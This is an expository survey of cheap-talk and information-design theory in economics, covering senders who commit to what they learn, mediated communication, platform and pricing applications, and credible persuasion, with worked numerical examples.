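*Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that a sender can then get his ideal outcome by cheap talk, even with a continuum of actions. Each action a ≥ 0 leads to an outcome, which the receiver wants to be 0 and the sender wants to be b, again with quadratic losses. Both know the outcome of the status quo, action 0, which is above b. Only the sender knows the outcomes of the other actions. The receiver believes they follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. If an action is x above one whose outcome she knows,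 she expects its outcome to be lower by d·x, with a variance of σ²x.

The sender recommends the smallest action with outcome b. The path is certain to reach b eventually, so such an action always exists. The receiver infers that every smaller action has an outcome above b, which is worse for her. She might still do better with a larger action. If she goes x beyond the recommendation, her expected payoff is

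−(b − dx)² − σ²x.

The first term improves as the expected outcome approaches 0, while the second is the cost of the added risk. At x = 0 the expression changes at the rate 2bd − σ², so she follows the recommendation if and only if

b ≤ σ²/(2d).

With d = σ² = 1, the limit is 0.5. If b is 0.4, following the recommendation gives her −0.16. Moving on by 0.4 would bring the expected outcome to 0, but the risk would lower her payoff to −0.4. If b is 1, she can raise her payoff from −1 to −0.75 by moving on by 0.5, so the equilibrium fails.

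When the equilibrium exists, the sender gets outcome b every time, as if he had chosen the action himself, so commitment couldn't improve his payoff. The receiver knows that he is biased and that some larger action would give her exactly what she wants, but she doesn't know which one. She is still better off with his advice. In the example with b = 0.4 and a status quo outcome of 2, her payoff without it would be at most −1.75.

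If b is below the limit, a small step beyond the recommendation lowers the receiver's payoff roughly in proportion to the size of the step. She would therefore still obey if the bias or the drift d were slightly larger. In the uniform-quadratic model, by contrast, the loss from a small step away from her best action is proportional to the square of the step's size, so even a slight change in her beliefs changes the action she takes.

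A limited range of actions can help a sender whose bias is above σ²/(2d). If the path doesn't reach b within the range, he recommends the action with the lowest outcome, which is also the receiver's best available action. She can't tell whether this has happened, but the possibility makes her more reluctant to override him, because every other action would then be worse for her. Aybas and Callander prove that the equilibrium exists for any bias smaller than the status quo outcome if the range is short enough, and that a larger bias requires a shorter range.

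The receiver may not comply even when she is uncertain about her best action. In another of their examples, she learns that the recommended action r has outcome b, but not whether outcomes rise or fall by 1 with each unit of action. Her ideal action is either r − b or r + b. If both are equally likely, she takes r as the best compromise. If the probability of r + b is 55%, she takes r + 0.1b instead. The sender would then shade his recommendation, so the equilibrium unravels.

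Their last example with only two unknowns is more robust, because the actions are whole numbers. The recommended action n again has outcome b, and the receiver knows that either n + 1 or n + 2 has outcome 0. Every other action has outcome 100b. She gets −b² if she follows the advice and −10,000b² if she guesses wrong, so she overrides it only if she is more than 99.99% sure which action is right.

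## Senders who learn only the recommendation

In the standard cheap-talk game, the sender knows the state when he speaks, but many advisers have to find out about it first. A bank relies on its research department, and a think tank commissions studies. Outsiders may see how such a sender does his research even if they can't check whether his advice matches the findings. He can then commit to what he will learn, but not to what he will say.

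Suppose the sender publicly chooses a signal policy whose messages are recommended actions, and he alone sees the message. If it is "take a", his belief about the state is the one the policy was meant to give the receiver. He passes the recommendation on if

Σ x(ω, a) [v(a, ω) − v(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every other action b in A*,

where the sum runs over states. This is the obedience inequality with the sender's payoffs in place of the receiver's. The interim constraint requires every term in the sum to be at least zero, whereas here only the total has to be. The sender can therefore recommend a in a state where he would prefer b, as long as he can't tell that state apart from others in which a is better for him.

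Learning more than the recommendation never makes it easier for the sender to be honest. If he is willing to say "take a" after each of several findings, he is also willing to say it when he can't tell those findings apart.

### An adviser who can't tell mediocre from bad

Recall the adviser whose investor loses 3 on a mediocre investment and ignores his advice because he would never say "wait" in M. Suppose he now hires a research firm that follows the policy he would choose with commitment and tells him only "invest" or "wait":

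| | G | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state and "invest" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of the state and "wait" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adviser's payoff if she invests | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If he said "invest" whenever the firm said "wait", he would gain 0.1 from the mediocre investments and lose 0.4 from the bad ones, a net loss of 0.3, so he relays "wait". He also relays "invest", which is worth 0.5 to him. The investor faces the same recommendations as under commitment, so she obeys, and he gets his full persuasion payoff of 0.5.

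The research firm does the policy's randomizing in M, so the adviser doesn't have to be indifferent there. He strictly prefers to report honestly, so a small change in his payoffs wouldn't tempt him to lie.

With two recommendations, honesty is worthwhile if it gives the sender at least as much as always making the same recommendation, whichever it is, and having the receiver obey. Honest reporting gives the adviser 0.5, while always saying "invest" would give him 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and always saying "wait" would give him 0.

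If the sender loses only 0.2 from a bad investment, always saying "invest" would give him 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52, so he would no longer report honestly. A different policy can't help, because no policy that the investor obeys gives the sender more than 0.5. His cheap-talk payoff is therefore 0. With two actions, a sender who chooses what to learn always gets either his persuasion payoff or his babbling payoff.

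The adviser is thus better off when bad investments hurt him more, even though the investor never makes one under the optimal policy. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, prove a similar result for a principal who tests a project, proposes it if she wishes, and needs an agent's consent to launch it. She can gain from lower payoffs in some states, because they make her less eager to propose the project after an unfavourable result. She may also do strictly better by not learning the state fully, even when learning is free. She never needs a test with more than two results, even if she doesn't know the agent's preferences, because if several results led her to propose the project, she would always report the one most likely to win consent.

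### Who chooses what the adviser learns

The investor gains nothing from the adviser's favourite policy, which leaves her indifferent when he says "invest". She would rather he learned only whether the investment is good. If it isn't, its state is M with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, so he would lose on average if she invested. He therefore reports honestly, and she invests only in G:

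| What the adviser learns | Adviser's payoff | Investor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the state is G | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The recommendation from his optimal policy | 0.5 | 0 |

*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives a similar example about an art dealer. A piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. The dealer earns 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling an obvious fake because of damage to her reputation. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying any fake. If the dealer can tell the two kinds of fake apart, she sells nothing. If she knows only whether the piece is an original, she sells the originals, and she and the buyer each have an expected payoff of 1/3.

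For games with two actions, they also give a fast method for finding the sender's best information. The method starts by recommending the sender's preferred action in every state. If the receiver wouldn't obey, it switches to her preferred action in states where the two disagree, beginning with those where the sender gives up least for each unit she gains. It stops as soon as she is willing to obey, so it splits at most one state between the two recommendations. If the sender would then report honestly, this is his best information. Otherwise, he can do no better than learning nothing.

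When the receiver has two actions, limiting the sender's knowledge never hurts the receiver if it helps the sender. He can gain only if his best equilibrium when he knew the state was babbling, which gives the receiver her no-information payoff. She can't get less than that from advice she chooses to follow.

### Where ignorance doesn't help

As mentioned earlier, choosing what to learn doesn't help a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. The reason is that his averaged constraint for a against b becomes

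[v(a) − v(b)] × (the probability of "take a") ≥ 0.

This holds only if v(a) ≥ v(b), as in the original constraint. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever he knows, so he still wants one when he learns only "acquit". The same applies when the receiver randomizes, so the think tank's best cheap-talk payoff also stays at 1.

The adviser's arrangement also fails if he can secretly investigate further. After receiving the recommendation "wait", he would want to find out whether the investment is mediocre or bad, so that he could say "invest" if it is mediocre. An investor who suspects this will stop obeying him. His public commitment to the research firm therefore works only if it also prevents him from learning more elsewhere.

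*Information Design in Cheap Talk* gives the general condition for games with two states: an equilibrium in which the sender commits to limited research is also an ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium if he couldn't gain by learning more while the receiver kept responding as before. A 2020 version of the paper considers a sender who can't commit to his research, which the receiver can't observe. Informative advice is then possible only if there is also an equilibrium in which he learns the state perfectly.

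A high enough cost of learning could protect the adviser's arrangement. When the recommendation is "wait", there is a 20% chance that the investment is mediocre, in which case the adviser would gain 1 by saying "invest" instead. So he would investigate only if doing so cost him less than 0.2.

In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei 2015), the sender pays for everything he learns. He passes all of it on in every equilibrium, because if he planned to give the same advice after two different findings, he could save money by not distinguishing them. In the uniform-quadratic version of this model, a sender with an upward bias can be more precise when he recommends larger actions, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria larger recommendations are less precise.

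### Two states and any number of actions

With more than two actions, a sender who limits what he learns may recover part of the value of commitment. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* shows how to find his best payoff when there are two states and finitely many actions, whatever his preferences.

With two states, the sender needs only two possible findings. Each can leave him either certain of the state or at a belief where the receiver is indifferent between two actions. If he is honest at his current beliefs, better information helps him choose between the two actions his advice leads to. As long as those actions stay the same, he can only gain by moving the two beliefs further apart, until each reaches certainty or a point where the receiver is indifferent. This leaves a finite number of pairs of beliefs to check. For each pair, the receiver may take a single action after each report,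 randomize after one, or randomize after both. With four actions, the search takes at most 32 checks.

In the game with four bets, the sender does best by learning just enough to believe that the state is 1 with probability 1/4 or 3/4. At 1/4, a cautious bet on state 0 is worth 1 to him and a cautious bet on state 1 is worth −1, so he reports honestly. At 3/4 these values are swapped, and he again reports honestly. The receiver is willing to bet cautiously after either report, so the sender gets his persuasion payoff of 1 without her randomizing.

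We can now divide the value of commitment into what the sender gains by committing to his research and what he would gain by also committing to report it honestly:

| Game | Ordinary cheap talk | Commitment to research only | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser who loses 1 in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adviser who loses 0.2 in B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four bets | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
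| Think tank | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

Whether a sender can say anything useful depends on how his preference between two actions changes with his belief. Suppose he reports honestly at two beliefs, and the receiver takes action a when the sender thinks state 1 is less likely and a′ when he thinks it is more likely. The sender must like a at least as much as a′ at the first belief and no more than a′ at the second, so his gain from a′ over a can't fall as state 1 becomes more likely. If it does fall for every pair of actions for which the receiver's gain rises, the sender can't convey any information, even if he and the receiver rank all the actions identically in one of the states.

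The sender benefits from advising the receiver at some prior if his gain rises whenever hers does and no action is worst for him in both states. He also benefits at some prior if no single action is at least as good for him, at every belief, as the one she would choose.

Losing the power to commit to honest reports can also lead a sender to learn more. Suppose a policymaker wants a small carbon tax whatever the climate risk. The public wants no tax if the risk is probably low, a small tax if it is uncertain and a high tax if it is probably high. With full commitment, the policymaker would choose research that can make the public just worried enough to accept a small tax. Without commitment, he would report that finding whatever the research showed. He does better with research that can find evidence of high risk strong enough to make the public indifferent between a small tax and a high one.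 If the public randomizes between the two, he no longer wants to exaggerate, because he dislikes a high tax when the risk is low.

### Coarser knowledge in the uniform-quadratic model

In *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025) describe a general trade-off in which better information lets the sender communicate more precisely but makes his messages less credible. They identify when an imperfect signal is strictly better for him and derive the best signal in the uniform-quadratic model.

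A simple signal recovers most of the value of commitment there. If the sender expects the state to be x on average, he wants the action x + b. He reports honestly if the next action up is at least 2b above x, because that action is then no closer to x + b than x is. If he learns only which of several equal intervals contains the state, he never knows that the state is at a boundary, and each interval needs to be only 2b long. In ordinary cheap talk, a sender at a boundary knows it and must be indifferent between the two adjacent intervals, so each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it.

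With b = 0.1, he can use five intervals instead of two, which reduces the average remaining variance from 0.0308 to 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.0033.

| Bias b | Ordinary cheap talk | Sender learns only the interval | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0408 | −0.0133 | −0.0100 |
| 0.05 | −0.0184 | −0.0033 | −0.0025 |
| 0.01 | −0.0034 | −0.00013 | −0.00010 |

When equal intervals of length 2b fit exactly, the gap is only b²/3, compared with about b/3 in ordinary cheap talk when b is small.

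When the intervals would put neighbouring actions too close together, mixing up some states can help. Suppose b = 0.13, so neighbouring actions must be at least 0.26 apart. At most three intervals are then possible, and the remaining variance is at least 0.0093. Four intervals of lengths 0.22, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.22 would give actions 0.11, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.89. The outer gaps of 0.25 are slightly too small, but the middle gap of 0.28 is larger than necessary. If the research finding swaps the two middle intervals in one case out of 28, the middle actions move to 0.37 and 0.63, and every gap becomes 0.26. The sender now reports all four findings honestly, and the remaining variance falls to 0.0069.

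Kreutzkamp and Lou find that optimal signals can have a form they call *bi-pooling*, in which two findings overlap within some intervals of states. *Essays on Theories of Information Economics and Industrial Organization* (2026) also concludes that dividing the states into separate intervals may not be optimal, because some overlap can make the sender's constraints easier to meet.

### Changing the conflict instead of the adviser's knowledge

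In all these cases, the sender becomes more credible by knowing less, so the receiver can't learn everything the sender might have known. Jain and Roy study a way to influence an adviser without limiting what he knows about his own subject. For example, headquarters wants a regional manager's advice on how much capacity to build because he knows local conditions. His bias towards building too much increases with future demand, which neither he nor headquarters knows. Before he gives his advice, headquarters can commission a public study of demand.

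After the study, the manager behaves like a sender in the uniform-quadratic model whose bias equals the expected conflict given the study's findings. The study can't reduce the expected conflict on average, but it can make it smaller after some findings and larger after others. This variation matters because the number of messages he can credibly send changes in jumps as the expected conflict changes.

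In Jain and Roy's main example, a fully revealing study would let the manager distinguish five ranges of local conditions when demand is weak, but his advice would be uninformative when demand is strong. The best study is less precise and lets him distinguish four ranges after one report and two after the other. A less precise study of this kind is optimal for about 40% of the priors they examine numerically.

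If headquarters sees only the published report, a blurred study gives it a worse forecast of demand. Headquarters can avoid this by keeping the raw data for its own decision and publishing a coarser version, since the manager's bias depends only on what he sees.

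## Recommendations passed through a mediator

A sender can also gain credibility by giving up control over which message the receiver hears. He learns the state, as in ordinary cheap talk, but reports it privately to a *mediator*. The mediator can't see the state and uses a fixed rule, known to both players, to turn the report into a recommendation. The rule usually involves chance, so the sender can't be sure which recommendation will follow from his report.

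### Honest reports

Let δ(a | ω) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a after the sender reports state ω. The sender may report any state, true or false. The receiver hears only the recommendation and may ignore it. If honest reporting and obedience are best responses to each other, they form a *communication equilibrium*, a concept that Roger Myerson (1982) and Françoise Forges (1986) developed.

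The receiver's obedience inequalities are the same as before. The sender's *honesty constraint* is

Σ δ(a | ω) v(a, ω) ≥ Σ δ(a | ω′) v(a, ω) for every pair of states ω and ω′,

where both sums run over actions. Under the interim constraint, every recommendation he makes in a state has to be at least as good for him as any other in use. Here he chooses between lotteries over recommendations, so an honest report may sometimes lead to one he dislikes, provided that a false report would be no better on average.

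In the game with four bets, suppose a mediator applies the committed sender's policy to the sender's report. The mediator recommends the cautious bet on the reported state with probability 3/4 and the other cautious bet with probability 1/4. An honest report gives the sender 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1, while a false one swaps the two probabilities and gives him −1. So he reports honestly and gets his persuasion payoff of 1, compared with 1/2 from cheap talk.

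A mediator can't help the adviser whose investor loses 3 on a mediocre investment. In states G and M, the adviser would make whichever report gave the highest chance of "invest", so the mediator's rule must give the same chance in both states. The investor would then lose money on average by obeying a recommendation to invest. The research firm in the previous section could help the adviser because it kept him from knowing that the state was M.

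The honesty constraints are linear in δ, so we can add them to the committed sender's linear program. With ten states and four actions, the program has 90 honesty constraints and 12 obedience constraints. A computer can therefore find the sender's best communication equilibrium quickly, although finding his best cheap-talk equilibrium is NP-hard.

The sender can do at least as well with a mediator as with cheap talk, because a mediator can reproduce any cheap-talk equilibrium. The mediator draws a message from the sender's equilibrium strategy in the reported state, then recommends an action drawn from the receiver's equilibrium response to that message. It can therefore randomize on the receiver's behalf, which the sender could not credibly do himself.

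Myerson and Forges proved a more general version of this, the *revelation principle*. However the players communicate, a mediator can produce the same outcome by receiving honest reports and making recommendations the players are willing to follow. For a single decision, a sender without commitment therefore can't achieve more by talking than the best communication equilibrium, even through a long conversation or a noisy channel.

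### A platform with three buyers

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) studies mediators for senders whose preferences don't depend on the state. In its main example, a seller lists a product on an online platform. Suppose the product is a laptop that suits either designers or gamers, and two of the three potential buyers are designers and one is a gamer. The laptop is worth 1 to a buyer it suits and 0 to anyone else, and its price is 1/3. The seller knows which group it suits but only wants to sell as many as possible.

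| Buyers' probability that the laptop suits gamers | Who buys | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | both designers | 2 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | everyone | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | the gamer | 1 |

Suppose the prior probability that the product suits gamers is 1/6. Without information, two buyers purchase it. Cheap talk can't raise expected sales, because every message must lead to the same sales, and at least one message leaves the probability at 1/6 or lower, where sales are 2.

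A committed seller would say "unclear" whenever the laptop suits gamers and 40% of the time when it suits designers, and "designers" otherwise. After "unclear", the posterior probability that the laptop suits gamers is 1/3, so everyone buys. Each message occurs half the time, and expected sales are 2.5.

The platform can't apply this policy to the seller's reports. Reporting "gamers" would always sell three laptops, while reporting "designers" would sell 2.4 on average, so he would always report "gamers". The platform can make that report less attractive by sometimes passing it on:

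| | "Designers" | "Unclear" | "Gamers" | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the report "designers" | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| After the report "gamers" | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 2.25 |
| Overall probability of the message | 10/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 | |
| Buyers' posterior for gamers | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | |
| Sales after the message | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

The seller now sells 2.25 laptops on average whichever report he makes, so he is willing to be honest. No other rule for the mediator gives him more. At any prior p below 1/3, his expected sales are 2 with cheap talk, 2 + p/(1 − 2p) with the best mediator and 2 + 3p with commitment.

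The buyers benefit too. Their combined surplus is 13/12 with the mediator and 1 under the committed seller's policy, because designers who get the message "gamers" don't buy a laptop that doesn't suit them. Corrao and Dai find that the buyers do better with this mediator than in any cheap-talk equilibrium when the prior is below 1/6.

The platform still has to commit to its rule. Whenever the rule requires it to say "gamers", it could sell two more laptops by saying "unclear", and the arrangement fails if buyers suspect that it does. When the rule is chosen matters less. Corrao and Dai cite a result by Koessler and Skreta that a sender with state-independent preferences can do just as well if he chooses the rule after learning the state, provided nobody can change it once he has reported.

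### Covariance and variance

When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, he ranks the lotteries the same way in every state. He will therefore report honestly only if every report gives him the same expected payoff. Corrao and Dai turn this requirement into a condition on the receiver's posteriors.

Let τ be the overall probability of a message, μ the posterior it produces and v the sender's expected payoff after it. By Bayes' rule, the report ω produces this message with probability τμ(ω)/p(ω). If every report is worth the sender's average payoff Σ τv, then

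Σ τ v μ(ω)/p(ω) = Σ τ v for every state ω,

where the sums run over messages. Multiplying by p(ω) and rearranging gives

Σ τ v [μ(ω) − p(ω)] = 0.

Since the posteriors average to the prior, the left-hand side is the covariance between the sender's payoff and the receiver's posterior. If it were positive for some state, reporting that state would lead to better messages than average, and the sender would report it even when the true state was different. In the platform example, the three terms for gamers are −20/96, 15/96 and 5/96, which sum to zero.

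| | Posteriors average to the prior | Receiver obeys | Restriction on the sender's payoff v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | yes | yes | none |
| Mediator | yes | yes | zero covariance with the posterior |
| Cheap talk | yes | yes | zero variance |

In cheap talk, v must be the same after every message. With a mediator, v can vary as long as the variation isn't correlated with the posterior, but the mediator must sometimes choose messages at random. *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives* (Corrao and Dai, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows that a mediator who always sends the same message after a given report achieves nothing beyond cheap talk. The average payoff from each report is then the payoff from its one message, so all the messages must give the same payoff.

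### Why the mediator can't close the whole gap

Corrao and Dai prove that a mediator gives a sender with state-independent preferences his persuasion payoff only if cheap talk already does. Suppose a mediated outcome gives him an average payoff of v̄. A committed sender could keep the same posteriors and responses but multiply the probability of each message by

1 + ε(v − v̄),

with ε small enough that no probability becomes negative. Messages worth more than average then occur more often, and the others less often. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because v − v̄ averages to zero. The posteriors still average to the prior, because changing the weights moves their average by ε times the covariance, which is zero. The receiver still obeys, since no posterior has changed.

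The sender's expected payoff rises by ε times the variance of v. If v varies, a sender with commitment can therefore do better than one who uses the mediator. If v doesn't vary, the sender gets the same payoff after every message, so the outcome is possible in cheap talk.

On the platform, v̄ is 2.25 and the variance is 5/16. With ε = 0.8, the probability of "designers" falls from 10/16 to 8/16, "unclear" rises from 5/16 to 8/16, and "gamers" falls to zero. This is exactly the committed seller's policy, and expected sales rise by 0.8 × 5/16 = 0.25, from 2.25 to 2.5.

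The theorem strengthens Lipnowski and Ravid's result about the value of commitment. In a finite game, for almost every prior, either the sender gets his ideal payoff from cheap talk or he gets less from even the best mediator than from commitment.

### When the mediator beats cheap talk

The platform gives the seller a reason to report honestly by offsetting a good message with a bad one. A message affects the honesty constraint more when its posterior is further from the prior. After "unclear", the seller sells one more laptop than under cheap talk, and the posterior is 1/6 from the prior. After "gamers", the seller sells one fewer, but the posterior is 5/6 from the prior, so the platform needs to send "gamers" only one-fifth as often. On average, the seller gains 5/16 of a laptop from "unclear" and loses 1/16 from "gamers", for a net gain of 1/4.

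Corrao and Dai show that, with finitely many actions and for almost every prior, a mediator helps the sender exactly when some straight line from the prior reaches first a belief worth more to him than his cheap-talk payoff, then one worth less. A belief's worth here is what he could get in some cheap-talk equilibrium if it were the prior. If the less valuable belief came first, the mediator would have to use it so often that the sender would lose overall.

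When the prior probability that the laptop suits gamers is 5/6, the mediator does not help the platform. The platform sells one laptop with cheap talk and would sell two on average with commitment. But no belief leads to fewer than one sale, so the platform has no message that leads to fewer sales than cheap talk to offset one that leads to more.

A mediator can't help the think tank with two reforms either. The status quo is the only outcome that gives it less than its cheap-talk payoff of 1. To deter it from falsely reporting that reform 2 is good, the mediator would have to recommend the status quo fairly often after that report. The lawmaker would then infer from a recommendation of the status quo that reform 2 was probably good, and would pass it instead.

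A third reform solves this problem. Suppose that each of three reforms is equally likely to be the good one and the lawmaker's payoffs are as before, so she passes a reform only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. The think tank gets 1, 2 or 3 from reforms 1, 2 and 3, and 0 from the status quo. Cheap talk gives it only 1. To secure 2, it would need every message to persuade her to pass reform 2 or 3, which would leave a probability of at most 1/4 for reform 1, less than its prior of 1/3. A mediator could use this rule:

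| Reform reported to be good | Status quo | Reform 1 | Reform 2 | Reform 3 | Think tank's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 18/11 |
| 2 | 2/11 | 0 | 9/11 | 0 | 18/11 |
| 3 | 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 6/11 | 18/11 |

All three reports are worth 18/11, or about 1.64. When the mediator recommends reform 2 or 3, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that the recommended reform is the good one. When it recommends the status quo, she knows that the good reform is 2 or 3 but is only 71% sure that it is 3, so she obeys. Corrao and Dai find the same pattern in a model of lobbying with three or more policies. Except at borderline priors, the mediator helps the lobbyist whenever cheap talk can't get him at least his second-best policy.

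We can now compare a mediator with a public commitment to limited research, the arrangement in the previous section:

| Game | Cheap talk | Commitment to research only | Best mediator | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whose investor loses 3 in M | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Four bets | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Think tank with two reforms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Think tank with three reforms | 1 | 1 | at least 1.64 | 2.33 |
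| Platform with a prior of 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Neither arrangement is always better. Limited research helps a sender who would gain from lying in some states but not on average across the states he can't tell apart. A mediator helps when a false report can lead to a recommendation the sender dislikes.

### Senders who care about the state

In the game with four bets, a mediator raises the sender's payoff from its cheap-talk level to its commitment level, so Corrao and Dai's theorem doesn't extend to senders whose payoffs depend on the state. *The Value of Mediated Communication* (Salamanca Lugo, 2016) describes an earlier example by Forges in which cheap talk gives the sender at most 3, the same as silence, while a mediator gives him his persuasion payoff of 4.

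In other games the mediator closes only part of the gap. One of Salamanca Lugo's examples has a financial analyst who knows whether the market is favourable and an investor who chooses one of three portfolios:

| | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 | Portfolio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, favourable market | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Analyst, unfavourable market | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Investor, favourable market | 3 | 1 | −3 |
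| Investor, unfavourable market | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The investor chooses portfolio 3 if her probability of a favourable market is below 1/5, portfolio 1 if it is above 1/2, and portfolio 2 in between. Suppose the prior is 0.1. A committed analyst would recommend portfolio 2 whenever the market is favourable and in 4/9 of the unfavourable cases, for an expected payoff of 1.1. If he instead reported to a mediator who applied this rule, he would be tempted to report a favourable market every time.

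The best mediator discourages the lie by sometimes recommending portfolio 1, which an analyst in an unfavourable market dislikes:

| Analyst's report | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 | Portfolio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10/19 | 9/19 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 4/19 | 15/19 |

If the market is unfavourable, an honest report gives him 2 × 4/19 = 8/19, and a false one also gives him 2 × 9/19 − 10/19 = 8/19. His overall payoff is 0.57, compared with 0.17 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

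Salamanca Lugo shows how to turn the mediator's problem into an ordinary persuasion problem with adjusted payoffs. Each honesty constraint has a *shadow price*, the rate at which the sender's best payoff would rise if the constraint were relaxed. Here, only the constraint that stops the analyst from falsely reporting a favourable market has a positive shadow price. The adjustment lowers an action's payoff in a favourable market if the action would reward this lie, and raises it if the action would punish the lie. In a favourable market, the payoff from portfolio 1 therefore rises from 1 to 5.74, and the payoff from portfolio 2 falls from 3 to −6.47. At the right shadow prices, a committed sender with the adjusted payoffs gets exactly what the original sender gets from the best mediator.

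The analyst needs three recommendations, although there are only two states. A committed sender never needs more recommendations than there are states, but a mediator may need extra ones to keep the sender honest. Salamanca Lugo proves that n² recommendations are enough for n states and gives a two-state example that requires four.

### A small gain with quadratic payoffs

In the uniform-quadratic model, a mediator improves on cheap talk only slightly. Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani showed in 2009 that with the best mediator the receiver's payoff is −b(1 − b)/3 for a bias b of up to 1/2. Jain and Roy compare this with the best cheap-talk equilibrium and find that, when it has N intervals, its payoff is lower by

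(2N²b − 1)²/(12N²).

| Bias b | Receiver's payoff from cheap talk | With the best mediator | With a committed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.0833 | −0.0700 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.0608 | −0.0533 | 0 |
| 0.125 | −0.0365 | −0.0365 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.0159 | −0.0158 | 0 |

The sender's payoff is lower than the receiver's by b² in every case, so he gains as much from the mediator as she does. The mediator adds nothing when the bias has the form 1/(2N²), such as 1/8 or 1/18. It is most useful when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, where direct talk conveys no information but a mediator still can. When the bias is small, limiting what the sender learns helps far more than a mediator does.

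### When the informed players also act

In all these games, the sender makes no decision after he reports. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study several players who each have private information and then choose an action. A player can both misreport and disobey the recommendation that follows, so the mediator has to deter both at once. The players' payoffs are quadratic, and each wants to choose a higher action when the others do.

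The main application is to firms that set prices and might share information through a trade association. A firm's report affects the prices its rivals will charge, and the firm can infer something about those prices from the recommendation it receives. Every firm that sells above cost would like its rivals to charge more. The mediator can therefore keep a firm honest only by giving it better information after a report that leads its rivals to charge less.

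If the firms have private information about their costs, this is impossible. High-cost firms charge more, so for the recommendations to be informative and obedient, firms that report high costs must on average face higher rival prices. But low-cost firms gain most from higher rival prices, because they earn more on each extra sale. They would therefore have the strongest incentive to report high costs, so no information is communicated, whatever the distribution of costs.

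If the private information is about demand, the firms that charge more also gain most from higher rival prices. A mediator can then ask each firm whether its demand is above or below some cutoff. If every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes reveals this, and otherwise it reveals nothing. A firm with low demand accepts lower rival prices in exchange for the chance to learn about its rivals.

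This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Suppose two firms have a marginal cost of 1, and each sells 1 + d − (its own price)/2 + (its rival's price)/4, where d is its private demand shock and averages zero. Mediated communication can be informative if and only if the lowest possible shock is below −0.6. This result assumes that shocks never fall below −0.75, so that firms don't price below cost. At a lower marginal cost, the firms earn more from each extra sale and gain more from misleading their rivals, so the lowest shock would have to be further below the average.

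Public announcements never work in this example, even when a mediator would. A firm's public announcement affects its rivals' prices but not what it hears from them, so the firm can't be rewarded with information for admitting to low demand.

Dai and Merotto also find that informative mediation can make every firm better off, whatever its demand. But whenever sharing information could raise the firms' joint profits, they would earn strictly more if the mediator could observe demand directly.

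## Observed message frequencies, repeated advice and checkable evidence

A cheap-talk sender can send any message in any state, and nobody can tell whether he followed his policy. He has fewer ways to deviate if the receiver can check something about his messages. She may know how often he sends each message or remember his past advice, or the messages may be evidence that he can hide but not fake.

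### Swapping messages without changing their frequencies

Many universities publish their grade distributions, but outsiders can't see whether the right students got each grade. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender in this position. He announces a policy, and the receiver sees the overall frequency of each message but not how he assigns messages to states. If the frequencies differed from those he announced, she would notice and could treat every message as uninformative. He can therefore deviate undetected only by swapping messages across states. A policy is *credible* if, given the receiver's responses, no such swap benefits the sender.

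Lin and Liu compare a used-car seller with a school. In both cases 30% of the cars or students are of high quality, and the buyer or employer accepts if the probability of high quality is at least 0.5. She gains 1 from accepting high quality and loses 1 from accepting low quality. The senders' payoffs are as follows:

| | Seller, if the car sells | Seller, if it doesn't | School, if the student gets a job | School, if not |
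|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Low quality | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The seller always wants to sell, but an unsold good car is still worth something to him. The school always wants to place its students, especially the good ones. With plain cheap talk, both would recommend everything, so nobody would listen. With commitment, both would use the prosecutor's policy, which passes all high-quality cases and 3/7 of the low-quality ones, so 60% pass.

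If the buyer sees only that 60% of the cars passed, the seller can fail all the good cars and pass bad ones instead. He still sells 60% of his cars but keeps the good ones, and his payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5. No other informative policy is credible. If the buyer buys after one message and not after another, some cars with the first message must be good and some with the second must be bad, and the seller gains by swapping them. He therefore sells nothing and gets 0.3, the value of keeping the good cars.

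If the school made the same swap, it would place weak students instead of strong ones, and its payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The school's optimal policy is therefore credible, and the school gets its full persuasion payoff.

The difference lies in how much each sender gains from acceptance in each state:

| | Gain from acceptance, high quality | Gain from acceptance, low quality | Effect of swapping one high for one low |
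|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Prosecutor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School | 2 | 1 | −1 |

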